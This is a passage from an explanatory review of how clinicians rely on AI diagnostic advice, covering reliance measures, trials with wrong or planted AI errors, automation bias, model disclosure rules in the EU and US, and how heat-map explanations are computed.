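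*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), a preprint, separates two ways in which reliance on AI can fall short. People may follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, or they may fail to tell good advice from bad. Chanda and colleagues' counts illustrate the difference with 219 decisions in which either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first. Physicians ended up right in 141 of them. They followed CORA in 127, assuming that those who gave up a right answer took CORA's. If they had followed it equally often but at random, they would have been right in about 119, so they had some ability to tell when to follow it. Always following CORA would have made them right in 171. The physicians would have done better on average by deferring more, although with complete deference they would have lost the 31 right answers they kept.

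The two measures leave out the 44 decisions in which the physician and the AI were both wrong. Physicians corrected none of these errors, which still matter to patients.

### When a source seemed to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues then divided the disagreements by whether the physician had judged that at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| | Citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
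|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians' judgements of the citations were somewhat informative. They judged that the citations supported CORA's answer in 71% of the disagreements in which CORA was right and in 48% of those in which it was wrong. But when they saw support for a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians did not reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer.

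The study can't show that the citations caused the switching, because the researchers did not randomise citation support. Physicians judged the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so one who had begun to doubt her own answer might both read a vague passage as supportive and change her answer. Chanda and colleagues told physicians to ignore whether they thought CORA was correct, but that is hard to do with the answer on the screen. The researchers propose a better test, which would randomly pair right and wrong answers with supportive, merely relevant or contradictory passages.

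The figures for resisting wrong advice also come from only 23 and 25 decisions. Their confidence intervals (17% to 53% and 79% to 100%) don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

There was also no separate control arm. Every physician answered first alone and then with CORA, so the 11.8-point gain includes the effect of a second look and the benefit of reading guideline passages, which physicians could have found without an LLM. The counts are some evidence that a second look alone contributed little, since otherwise physicians would probably have corrected a few of the 44 answers on which CORA was also wrong. This evidence is weak because those questions may have been unusually hard and CORA's wrong answers may have discouraged further thought.

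### What asking for a first answer does

Recording a first answer may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. A clinician who has committed to an answer may defend it and accept less advice than she otherwise would. She has also thought the case through, which could make her better at spotting a wrong suggestion. In a clinic, she might see the AI's output with the X-ray and never form an independent view. Measured reliance could therefore be higher or lower than reliance in practice.

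Researchers can weaken clinicians' commitment to their first answer by collecting it on an earlier day. Nicolson and colleagues waited at least 24 hours before showing clinicians the AI's estimates. But people's answers vary from day to day even without advice, and after a delay the measures count some of that variation as reliance. Researchers can test directly whether giving a first answer affects the final one by asking a randomly chosen half of the clinicians for a first answer and comparing the final answers of the two halves.

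The two relative measures also have the practical drawback of using few of the decisions. Relative self-reliance in the CORA study is calculated from 48 of 736 decisions, about one per physician, which is too few to describe individuals. Such decisions become rarer as the AI gets better, and there are only 3.5 in 100 in the earlier example of an AI that is right 95% of the time.

### Trials that ask only once

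Many parallel-arm trials collect a single diagnosis from each clinician, made either with or without the advice. This does not disrupt the clinician's usual way of working, and randomisation still gives a fair estimate of the advice's average effect. Researchers can also estimate the average benefit of correct advice and the average harm of incorrect advice by comparing the arms separately for each.

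They can also estimate how many clinicians the advice swayed. Among those who would otherwise have disagreed with the AI, the share swayed is

(agreement with advice shown − agreement with advice hidden) ÷ (100% − agreement with advice hidden)

For wrong suggestions in the Madrid copilot trial, this formula puts the share of physicians swayed at (57 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40), or about 28%. It assumes that seeing a diagnosis suggested never makes a physician reject it when she would otherwise have given it. If that does happen, the true share swayed is higher. The formula estimates relative AI reliance for the whole group when the advice is right, but it doesn't give the counterpart of relative self-reliance when the advice is wrong, because some physicians who would have disagreed with the suggestion would have given a different wrong diagnosis.

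Researchers can't tell from this calculation which clinicians the advice swayed. Of every 57 physicians who gave the AI's wrong diagnosis, about 40 would have given it anyway and 17 gave it because of the AI, but their answers are identical. Researchers can still compare the average effect on residents with that on specialists. They can't calculate how many right answers physicians abandoned, because wrong advice may also prompt some physicians to think again and find the right diagnosis, which would offset part of the loss.

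## What happens when the AI is wrong

Clinicians usually become less accurate when AI advice is wrong, and experience reduces this harm but does not eliminate it. It is much less clear whether they defer to machines more than to other sources of advice.

### Strict and loose automation bias

Researchers can measure strict automation bias (extra deference because the advice comes from a machine) by changing only the apparent source of the advice. If, for example, physicians accept a wrong diagnosis 50% of the time when they believe an AI made it and 40% when they believe a radiologist did, the strict bias is 10 percentage points.

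*Trust or Verify?*, the protocol of the Pakistani trial of ChatGPT-4o, uses "automation bias" in its looser sense, for any harm from wrong advice. It defines the degree of automation bias as the difference in accuracy between physicians given flawed advice and physicians given unaltered advice. Both groups knew that their advice came from ChatGPT, so this difference can't show whether physicians followed the advice because it came from a machine.

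Trials of wrong advice make three different comparisons:

- Wrong AI advice against right AI advice shows how much clinicians' accuracy depends on the AI being right.
- Wrong AI advice against no advice shows how much harm the advice does.
- The same wrong advice under an AI's name or a person's shows whether the machine source matters. Only this comparison tests for strict automation bias.

### Wrong advice against right advice

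*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan of physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on LLMs. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with planted errors in three vignettes scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint; NEJM AI later published the trial).

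That average covers all six vignettes, although only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the loss on the flawed vignettes was about 28 points. Physicians' first-named diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group given unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group given flawed advice. On the same assumption, the second group was right in roughly 62% of the flawed vignettes. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on physicians who saw the errors was probably larger.

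The control group had good AI advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad advice with the lack of good advice. A physician who spotted a planted error, ignored the recommendation and worked alone could still have scored below a control physician helped by ChatGPT.

The 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found much larger gaps. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 80% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists scored 81% and 25%, and very experienced ones 82% and 46%. But the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the others. No radiologist in the experiment read them without a suggestion, so nobody knows how many they would have got right alone.

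Three dermatology studies also recorded clinicians' answers without the AI. Their published counts show that the difference in clinicians' accuracy between correct and incorrect AI advice can be a misleading measure of harm.

| Study | AI right: accuracy alone | AI right: accuracy with AI | AI wrong: accuracy alone | AI wrong: accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | 67% | 70% | 51% | 44% |
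| Wies and colleagues | 70% | 82% | 49% | 34% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 73% | 90% | 52% | 34% |

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, 89.6% of physicians' decisions were correct when CORA was right and 33.7% when CORA was wrong, a gap of 55.9 points. Correct advice raised physicians' accuracy by 16.1 points and wrong advice lowered it by 18.5. The remaining 21.3 points existed before they saw any advice, because the questions CORA got wrong were also harder for physicians. The harm from wrong advice therefore accounted for only about a third of the gap. It also accounted for about a third in the data of Wies and colleagues, and closer to a quarter in those of Küper and colleagues.

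### Wrong advice against no advice

In the same three studies, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 7, 15 and 18 points compared with clinicians' own earlier answers. Jabbour and colleagues also found that clinicians did worse with deliberately biased models than without advice. These comparisons give better estimates of harm, although answers in the dermatology studies could also have changed because clinicians looked at each case twice.

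An AI can also mislead clinicians when it fails to flag an abnormality. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted the same 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when using the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers and cancers were the same in both conditions, so harder cases can't explain the drop. However, the study was small, and its examinations included far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see.

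When the AI misses a cancer, the reader has no suggestion to question. These readers needed to search the unmarked parts of the image as carefully as they would have done alone, because checking every region the AI marked would not have helped them find the missed cancer.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested an AI that reads notes about a child, underlines sentences that match the official criteria for autism, and suggests a diagnosis based on how many criteria it finds. Each of 21 clinicians judged four real cases, two with the AI and two without. Accuracy was 57% with the AI and 67% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

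When the AI was wrong, trainees were never right and fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time, but the published percentages imply that only ten decisions involved wrong advice. Trainees made four of them, all wrong, and trained clinicians got four of the other six right. If those four right answers had fallen at random among the ten decisions, there would have been about a 1 in 14 chance of all four going to trained clinicians. Trained clinicians also did slightly worse when the AI was right (56%) than when it was wrong, which is another sign that the figures are noisy.

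The main analysis compares the two children whose cases the AI got wrong with children whose cases it got right. The design would have allowed a fairer comparison between wrong advice and no advice for the same two children, because other participants judged their cases without seeing the AI's advice.

### The same advice from a machine or a colleague

The 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues tested strict automation bias by labelling the same advice as an AI's or a radiologist's. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 specialists in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them.

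Accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice among radiologists and 38 points lower among the other participants. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI or from a radiologist made no significant difference in either group, and the label's effect was not detectably different when the advice was wrong.

The experiment found no strict automation bias, but it could have missed a moderate one. The published estimate for radiologists is compatible with the label doubling the odds of a correct answer, which would raise a 50% chance of rejecting wrong advice to 67%.

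Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they didn't reject it more often. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings didn't reflect what radiologists thought.

People wrote all the advice in this experiment, so it shows the effect of labelling advice as AI-generated, but not the effect of an AI's actual writing style or errors. It also took place before physicians had used tools like ChatGPT, and those who now get good answers from an LLM every day might react to the label differently.

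### Are a machine's errors different?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the Pakistani result shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, which physicians also face when they consult a colleague. The label experiment supports them. The Pakistani trial can't show whether physicians give special weight to a machine's advice, because no group in it received the same errors from a human consultant. It did show that wrong advice harms physicians' performance even after training, which matters to patients whatever the cause.

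The fluency of LLMs' writing may make their mistakes unusually convincing, a risk NEJM Clinician calls a "fluency trap". Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

The closest evidence comes from a chest-imaging study at Seoul National University Hospital, published in *Radiology* in August 2026. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* credits the study to Taehee Lee and colleagues, while AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* credits it to a team led by Jiyoung Song. Ten readers first interpreted 100 cases alone, then had help in a second session from one of two LLMs, assigned at random. GPT-5, which worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases, and GPT-4o, which worked from the images themselves, was right in 27%.

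Readers were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when the LLM gave a better rationale (odds ratio 1.71). For a reader with an even chance of accepting a wrong suggestion, this would raise the chance to 63%. In one case, the LLM suggested synovial sarcoma when the correct diagnosis was a fibrous tumour of the lining of the lung. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. Better rationales also made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79), so they seem to have made advice more persuasive whether or not it was correct.

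This doesn't settle the dispute. The researchers did not randomise the quality of the rationales, so the wrong diagnoses with good rationales may also have been closer to the truth. Even if fluency causes the extra errors, a well-spoken colleague might have the same effect. To test this, researchers would need to give physicians wrong advice in an LLM's words and in a typical consultant's words, with each version labelled as an AI's for some physicians and a person's for others.

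Another reply is that machine errors occur on a larger scale. A consultant's mistaken belief affects the patients of doctors who ask her, but a model with a systematic fault can repeat it for every similar patient in every hospital that uses it. Relying on the same model also weakens second opinions. Two physicians who each make independent mistakes in 10% of cases will both be wrong in only 1%, but if both follow a model that is wrong in 10% of cases, they will both be wrong in 10%.

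A faulty model can affect more patients than a single mistaken consultant, so hospitals have good reason to monitor it more closely. But scale doesn't make an individual physician more likely to follow wrong advice, so it doesn't rebut Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's explanation of why physicians in the trial made mistakes.

Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask for a colleague's opinion after reviewing the case, and can then discuss it. Some AI tools may show a diagnosis before physicians have reviewed the case, which could lead them to search mainly for findings that fit. The researchers suggest that giving advice only on request might reduce over-reliance. Physicians in the Pakistani trial could already choose whether to consult the AI, and its errors still worsened their performance, although they might have done even worse if the advice had appeared automatically.

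### Which clinicians are misled

Experience gave some protection in most of these studies. In the mammography experiment, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI was right, and their accuracy diverged only when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high on the BI-RADS scale. In screening, such errors lead to unnecessary tests more than to missed cancers. In the Seoul study, greater expertise was associated with lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54).

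Experts are more likely than trainees to know the right answer already, which gives them a better reason to reject a wrong one from the AI. These results therefore don't show that experts are more suspicious of AI. To separate knowledge from suspicion, a study has to compare experts and trainees on cases that both got right without AI, as the relative self-reliance measure does.

Among physicians with similar training, it is hard to predict who will be misled. Gaube and colleagues found that 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians were wrong both times they received wrong advice, and they called these physicians "susceptible". Another 28% of radiologists and 17% of the others rejected wrong advice both times. None of the measured personal characteristics predicted who was susceptible.

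Chance could explain most of this variation. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would reject neither and 25% would reject both, close to the observed 28% for each. Two cases per physician are too few to identify people who are consistently easy to mislead, so a hospital should not use such a test to decide who needs supervision.

### Which errors mislead them

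The effect of wrong advice seems to depend a good deal on the case. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the X-rays on which physicians did much better with right advice than with wrong advice included two with disease in places that readers often overlook, behind the heart and at the very top of the lungs. A physician who forgets to check there has no finding of their own to compare with the advice. On another X-ray, physicians did fairly well with either kind of advice, presumably because the findings were clear enough for them to recognise the wrong advice.

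Advice is also more dangerous when it is hard to check. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, users defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. A clinician may need only seconds to check whether a marked spot on an X-ray is a shadow, but checking an LLM's argument for a rare disease may take as much work as making the diagnosis.

Researchers who plant errors in the AI's advice partly determine how much harm they find. They can instead leave the model's own mistakes in place. One trial did this, giving 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, some with GPT-4's advice, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* and the trial report, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. These mistakes are realistic for that model, but researchers can't choose how many there are or how serious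 they are.

### Why planted error rates don't predict harm in practice

Researchers planted errors in 25% to 50% of cases in the X-ray, mammography and Pakistani trials, and few hospitals would knowingly use a model that was wrong so often. To estimate the effect of a better model, researchers need to separate how often it errs from how much harm each error does. If right advice raises accuracy by *g* points, wrong advice lowers it by *h* points, and a share *e* of the advice is wrong, the average change in accuracy is

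(1 − e) × g − e × h

In the CORA study, *g* was 16.1, *h* was 18.5 and *e* was 12.5%, which gives the observed gain of 11.8 points. If the physicians had reacted the same way to a model that was wrong half the time, they would have lost about 1 point overall, and with a model that was wrong 2% of the time, they would have gained about 15.

Physicians would probably react differently in practice, however. After months without seeing an error, a physician has less reason to check the advice and may miss a mistake that she would have noticed in a trial with many errors. Such a trial may therefore overestimate how often physicians catch errors in practice, even though it also overestimates the total harm.

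Suppose CORA were wrong only 2% of the time and, in those cases, physicians lost every right answer they would otherwise have given. Their accuracy in those cases would fall by 52 points instead of 18.5, but their average accuracy across all cases would still rise by nearly 15 points. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but a hospital might reasonably reject the model if its rare errors were missed cancers and most of its corrections concerned harmless moles.

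There is only indirect evidence that clinicians catch fewer of an AI's errors when those errors are rare. In a study of X-ray reading described by Imaging Technology News (2023), readers used either a more accurate or a less accurate AI without knowing there were two. Readers with the more accurate AI changed their answers more often, and their detection improved more. They evidently responded to the AI's quality, but they may simply have accepted more correct advice. A direct test would give clinicians the same wrong advice on the same cases and vary how often the rest of the advice was wrong.

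At an AI error rate of 2%, researchers would need 10,000 decisions to observe 200 responses to wrong advice. They could save effort by showing every clinician a long run of correct advice and then planting a single error, but each clinician would then provide only one response to wrong advice.

Even a clinician who reasons perfectly will follow some wrong advice if errors are rare. Suppose she is 80% sure that a patient has heart failure and 20% sure it is pneumonia, and the AI diagnoses pneumonia. If the AI is right for 97% of patients, the same calculation as for the earlier pneumonia patient raises the probability of pneumonia to 89%. She should switch, although the new diagnosis will occasionally be wrong. If the AI is right for only 70% of patients, the probability is 37% and she should keep her diagnosis. Whether following wrong advice is reasonable or unduly deferential therefore depends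 on the model's accuracy. Qazi and colleagues later tested whether giving physicians that figure reduces the harm from planted errors.

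## The argument for telling clinicians about the model

Supporters of disclosure argue that clinicians who know more about a model will follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. This argument has five premises, any of which can be false.

### Five premises

Suppose a hospital knows that its model rates heart failure as highly likely in every patient with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more, one of the faults that Jabbour and colleagues built in on purpose. The hospital adds a note about this beside the advice. A clinician then sees a patient with a BMI of 34, for whom the AI puts heart failure at 90%. The note will improve her reliance on the AI only if all of these are true:

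- She notices the note. With a full ward, she may not read past the diagnosis.
- She understands it. The fault affects heart failure in heavier patients, so the note is no reason to doubt what the model says about a thin patient.
- The note separates right advice from wrong. It does so if the model's heart-failure advice is wrong more often in patients with a BMI of 30 or more than in others.
- She adjusts in the right direction and by the right amount. The model would have given this patient a high score whatever was wrong with him, so she should ignore the score and return to her own estimate. Ruling out heart failure because the model suggested it would be a new mistake.
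- The note doesn't itself persuade her. A frank admission could make the developer seem trustworthy, and she might check the model's other advice less carefully.

A note explaining how the model works can't improve decisions, except by luck, if nobody reads or understands it. If it doesn't help a clinician tell the model's right advice from its wrong advice, acting on it will lead her to reject both equally. If she overreacts, she will rely on the model too little instead of too much. If the note makes the model more persuasive, she may follow more of its errors in other cases.

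Each premise needs a different test.

| Premise | How to test it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians notice the disclosure | Randomise whether it appears beside the advice or behind a link, and record who looks at it | Few clinicians look, wherever it appears |
| They understand it | Ask them which patients in a new set of vignettes it applies to | They do no better than clinicians who never saw it |
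| It separates right advice from wrong | Run the model on cases with known diagnoses, and compare its confidence or explanations for right and wrong answers | They look much the same |
| Clinicians adjust correctly | Randomise who sees the disclosure, record judgements before and after the advice, and compare the changes with those the model's error rates justify | Clinicians move too far, too little or the wrong way |
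| The disclosure doesn't itself persuade | Compare it with a sham that looks the same, such as a heat map from another patient | The sham also makes clinicians accept more wrong advice |

Testing whether a disclosure separates correct advice from incorrect advice doesn't require recruiting clinicians to make diagnoses, so it makes sense to do this first. A sham disclosure is this field's closest equivalent to a placebo. It is easy to make, since researchers have already shown clinicians random confidence figures in vignette experiments.

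Many disclosure trials only compare advice with and without the disclosure, which tests all five premises together. If reliance becomes more appropriate, the disclosure works, whatever the reason. If it doesn't, the researchers can't tell whether clinicians missed the disclosure, misread it or correctly ignored it because it was uninformative.

### Why "80% accurate" doesn't show which advice to reject

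Suppose a clinician knows only that a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. That figure can help her decide how sure of her own diagnosis she should be before overruling the model. It can't help her find the 20 wrong answers, because as far as she can tell, every piece of advice has the same 80% chance of being right. If she had been too sceptical, she would now follow the model more often and be right more often on average, but she would also follow more of its wrong advice. To follow more of its right advice and less of its wrong advice, she needs information that differs from case to case.

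A "high confidence" flag could provide it. Assume that the model flags 75% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones. In 100 cases, it flags 60 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so

chance that flagged advice is right = 60 ÷ (60 + 5) = 92%

The unflagged advice consists of 20 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so it is right 57% of the time. Other flagging rates give very different results, even though the model is right 80% of the time in every row:

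| Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Chance that flagged advice is right | Chance that unflagged advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 92% | 57% |
| 75% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 67% |

The flag multiplies the odds that the advice is right by the ratio of the two flagging rates. The odds start at 4 to 1 (80 to 20). In the first row the ratio is 3, which raises the odds to 12 to 1, or a 92% chance that the advice is right. In the second row the ratio is 1, so the flag leaves the odds unchanged. In the third row the model expresses high confidence in almost all its advice, so the flag changes the odds very little.

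The same logic applies to explanations. A heat map that highlights the lower lungs in nearly every patient can't help a clinician reject a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia, even if it accurately shows what the model used.

An informative flag can let a clinician and an AI together outperform either alone. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, the clinician alone is right in 70% of cases, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's answers or its flags. If she knows only that the AI is 80% accurate, her best policy is to follow it whenever they disagree, which gives 80 right answers in 100. With the flag from the first row, she can follow the AI's 65 flagged answers, of which 60 are right. If she uses her own judgement in the other 35 cases, she will get 24.5 of them right on average, for a total of 84.5.

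This 4.5-point gain depends heavily on assuming that her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for clinicians too, as the dermatology questions in the CORA study were. If she were right in fewer than 57% of the unflagged cases, she would do better to follow the AI there as well, and the flag would not change any of her decisions.

The gain shrinks further if the other premises fail. If 80% of clinicians notice the flag, 80% of those understand it, and 80% of those act on it correctly, only 51% use it as intended. The average gain falls to 2.3 points if the rest follow the AI. If the flag makes the whole system look so rigorous that everyone follows the unflagged advice too, there is no gain.

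A small trial could easily miss such an effect. If clinicians' scores had a standard deviation of 16 points, a parallel-arm trial would need about 760 clinicians per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.3-point gain.

### What doctors want to know

The supporters' simplest argument is that doctors already expect this kind of information about every other test. Kuang, Fong and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors at a Singapore clinic where an AI sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal (*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, 2026). One doctor wanted to know the AI's sensitivity, its specificity and the standard it had been compared against, as she would for any investigation. Another had attended a briefing on the AI's performance and said its high sensitivity gave her "mental reassurance" that an X-ray reported as normal probably was normal.

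Her conclusion was reasonable, but sensitivity alone doesn't support it, because sensitivity measures only how the AI performs on abnormal X-rays. She needed the negative predictive value, the share of "normal" results that are right, which also depends on how common abnormal X-rays are. When the clinic's team tested the AI locally, its sensitivity was 93.2%, its specificity 71.7% and its negative predictive value 91.3%. These figures imply that about half of the test X-rays were abnormal.

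If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same but only 10% of X-rays were abnormal, 99% of "normal" results would be right. Only 27% of "abnormal" results would be right, compared with 77% if half the X-rays were abnormal. Two doctors given the same accurate briefing could therefore need to draw very different conclusions from it, depending on how common abnormal X-rays are in their clinics.

The figures may not even have held in the Singapore clinic. Over ten weeks in 2025, the AI labelled 70% of 587 X-rays as abnormal. If its sensitivity and specificity were the same as in the local test, about 64% of those X-rays would have been truly abnormal. That seems high for primary care, so the AI may have raised false alarms more often than it did in the test. Some doctors told Kuang and colleagues that it tended to "overcall".

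### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Accountability would be one reason for supporters to want disclosure even if it never changed a diagnosis. Doctors in the Singapore study worried about their legal responsibility if they relied on the AI. It seems unfair to hold clinicians responsible for following a model when the developer knew about a fault and didn't tell them. But disclosure can also help a developer shift the blame, because once it has listed a fault deep in a manual, it can argue that the hospital should have known.

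Disclosure also helps hospitals and clinicians make informed choices. A hospital needs to know a model's training data and error rates before buying it, and a clinician may reasonably refuse to use a model that nobody has tested on patients like hers. Clinicians also have legal duties that require some knowledge of the tools they use. The US health-IT office, ONC, argued in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) that information about decision-support tools would help clinicians comply with federal rules against discrimination.

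Disclosure can also help people find faults after they have occurred. An investigator with hundreds of stored predictions, heat maps and patient records might notice that every patient over a certain weight received the same diagnosis. The investigator would also need to know which version of the model produced each prediction.

These are good reasons to record and share information about a model, but most of them don't require showing that information to clinicians during diagnosis. Purchasing committees and safety investigators can read a long document with little risk that it will lead them to follow wrong advice about a patient. If trials found that a heat map increased over-reliance, a hospital could remove it from the clinician's screen and still store it for investigators.

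### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has two articles on this subject, both for "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, this requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I. In 2026, lawmakers postponed the requirement to these dates. Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device would normally come under Annex I, which covers products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

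The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on the system too much, which the Article calls automation bias.

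A warning about automation bias gives clinicians a reason to be more careful in general, but it contains no information about the model that would help them decide which advice to doubt. It could therefore make them reject right and wrong advice alike. Information about the model's limitations could help more, if it identified the patients for whom the model tends to be wrong.

The duty is also hard to enforce, a problem that Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. A regulator can much more easily check whether a manual mentions automation bias than whether a doctor was aware of it when she accepted a diagnosis. Article 14 requires providers to make good oversight possible but doesn't specifically require a trial showing that clinicians catch more errors as a result.

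### The United States withdraws a disclosure rule

ONC, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but Medicare payments depend on it, and 99% of hospitals had certified software in 2024, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). From 2025, ONC's certification standard for decision support included "source attributes", which are facts about how a predictive tool was designed and tested and are often called a model card. ONC encouraged clinicians to ask their managers and software developers to show them the source attributes.

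ONC has since reversed this policy. It proposed removing the model-card requirements in December 2025 and published the final rule on 28 October 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that, from 28 December 2026, the rule removes all the source-attribute requirements and developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Developers can still provide model cards, and hospitals can require them in contracts.

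ONC's proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In the final rule, ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the model cards. If those reports are right, the cards could hardly have affected diagnoses.

The reported low use is weak evidence against disclosure in general. The developers who reported it stood to save money if the requirements were removed, and clinicians who ignore a long model card might still read one line beside the advice. Hospital committees may also have needed the cards even if clinicians rarely used them. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026), and other hospital and clinician commenters objected that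 removing them would leave providers to vet AI themselves. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC may return to the subject in its next rule.

### Disclosure as a way out of device regulation

Under a 2016 US law, decision-support software is exempt from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that the software is intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Developers therefore have a strong incentive to show the basis for their software's advice.

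Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption. The chest X-ray and eardrum classifiers described earlier would not qualify, whatever they disclosed, but an LLM that works from written notes might.

The FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), final guidance that replaced a 2022 version. According to National Law Review, the agency will now consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation. That is sensible, because a doctor with two minutes to treat a collapsing patient can't read the studies behind a recommendation.

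Clinicians who have time to review the basis for a recommendation may still miss what is wrong with it. The physicians in the CORA study judged the sources for every answer and still changed some of their own correct answers to wrong ones.

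## Heat maps, image annotations and similar cases as explanations

Developers usually explain an image classifier's advice with pictures, because it can't cite a textbook passage for its diagnosis as CORA did. They may colour the parts of an X-ray that most affected the result, point an arrow at the abnormality, or show a similar case beside the patient's image. In several trials, clinicians were a few percentage points more accurate with such explanations, mostly when the advice was right. No trial has clearly shown that pictures help clinicians reject wrong advice.

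### How software makes a heat map

Jabbour and colleagues used a common method called Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). An image classifier passes an X-ray through layers of small filters, which respond to patterns such as an edge or a patch of haze. By the last of these layers, the image has shrunk to a coarse grid. For each pattern, the network has a "feature map", which records how strongly the pattern appears in each cell of the grid. To explain the score for one diagnosis, the software then does the following:

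1. It calculates how much the score would rise if a pattern became slightly stronger in each cell, and averages the results to give that feature map a weight.
2. It multiplies every feature map by its weight and adds the maps together, cell by cell.
3. It sets negative totals to zero, which leaves only the cells that pushed the score up.
4. It stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

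The heat in any cell is therefore

max(0, w₁ × A₁ + w₂ × A₂ + …)

where each *A* is the strength of a pattern in that cell and each *w* is the weight of its feature map. Suppose a pneumonia model has only two feature maps, one for haze with a weight of 0.5 and one for sharp rib edges with a weight of −0.2. A cell at the base of the lung has a haze value of 4 and a rib value of 1, so its heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1, or 1.8. A cell near the collarbone has no haze and a rib value of 3. Its total is −0.6, so it stays uncoloured.

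### What a heat map leaves out

A heat map shows which areas of an image supported the model's diagnosis but not which features in those areas did, as Nicolson and colleagues point out. Heat over the base of both lungs could mean that the model responded to infection, fluid from a failing heart or the shadow of soft tissue. A clinician who already suspects pneumonia can easily assume that the model relied on the same signs she did.

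The colours can also make weak evidence look strong. Software often rescales them for each image, so the warmest area is bright even if it barely raised the score. Step 3 removes the evidence against the diagnosis. Some methods also reveal little about the model. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which many methods of this general kind produced explanations that did not depend on the underlying model.

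In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps appeared only when the model scored a diagnosis above 50 out of 100, according to the registry record on Syfrah. Clinicians could use them to question a wrong diagnosis, but not to notice a disease the model had wrongly ruled out.

### Arrows, boxes and similar cases

An annotation is an arrow or box that marks an abnormality. It is easier to read than a heat map because it marks a specific spot. In the two annotation experiments described below, radiologists drew the marks without a model. These marks show where an expert would expect to see the disease, so they can't reveal that a model has used the wrong part of the image. A heat map can in principle reveal this error, for example by highlighting bones when the diagnosis concerns the lungs.

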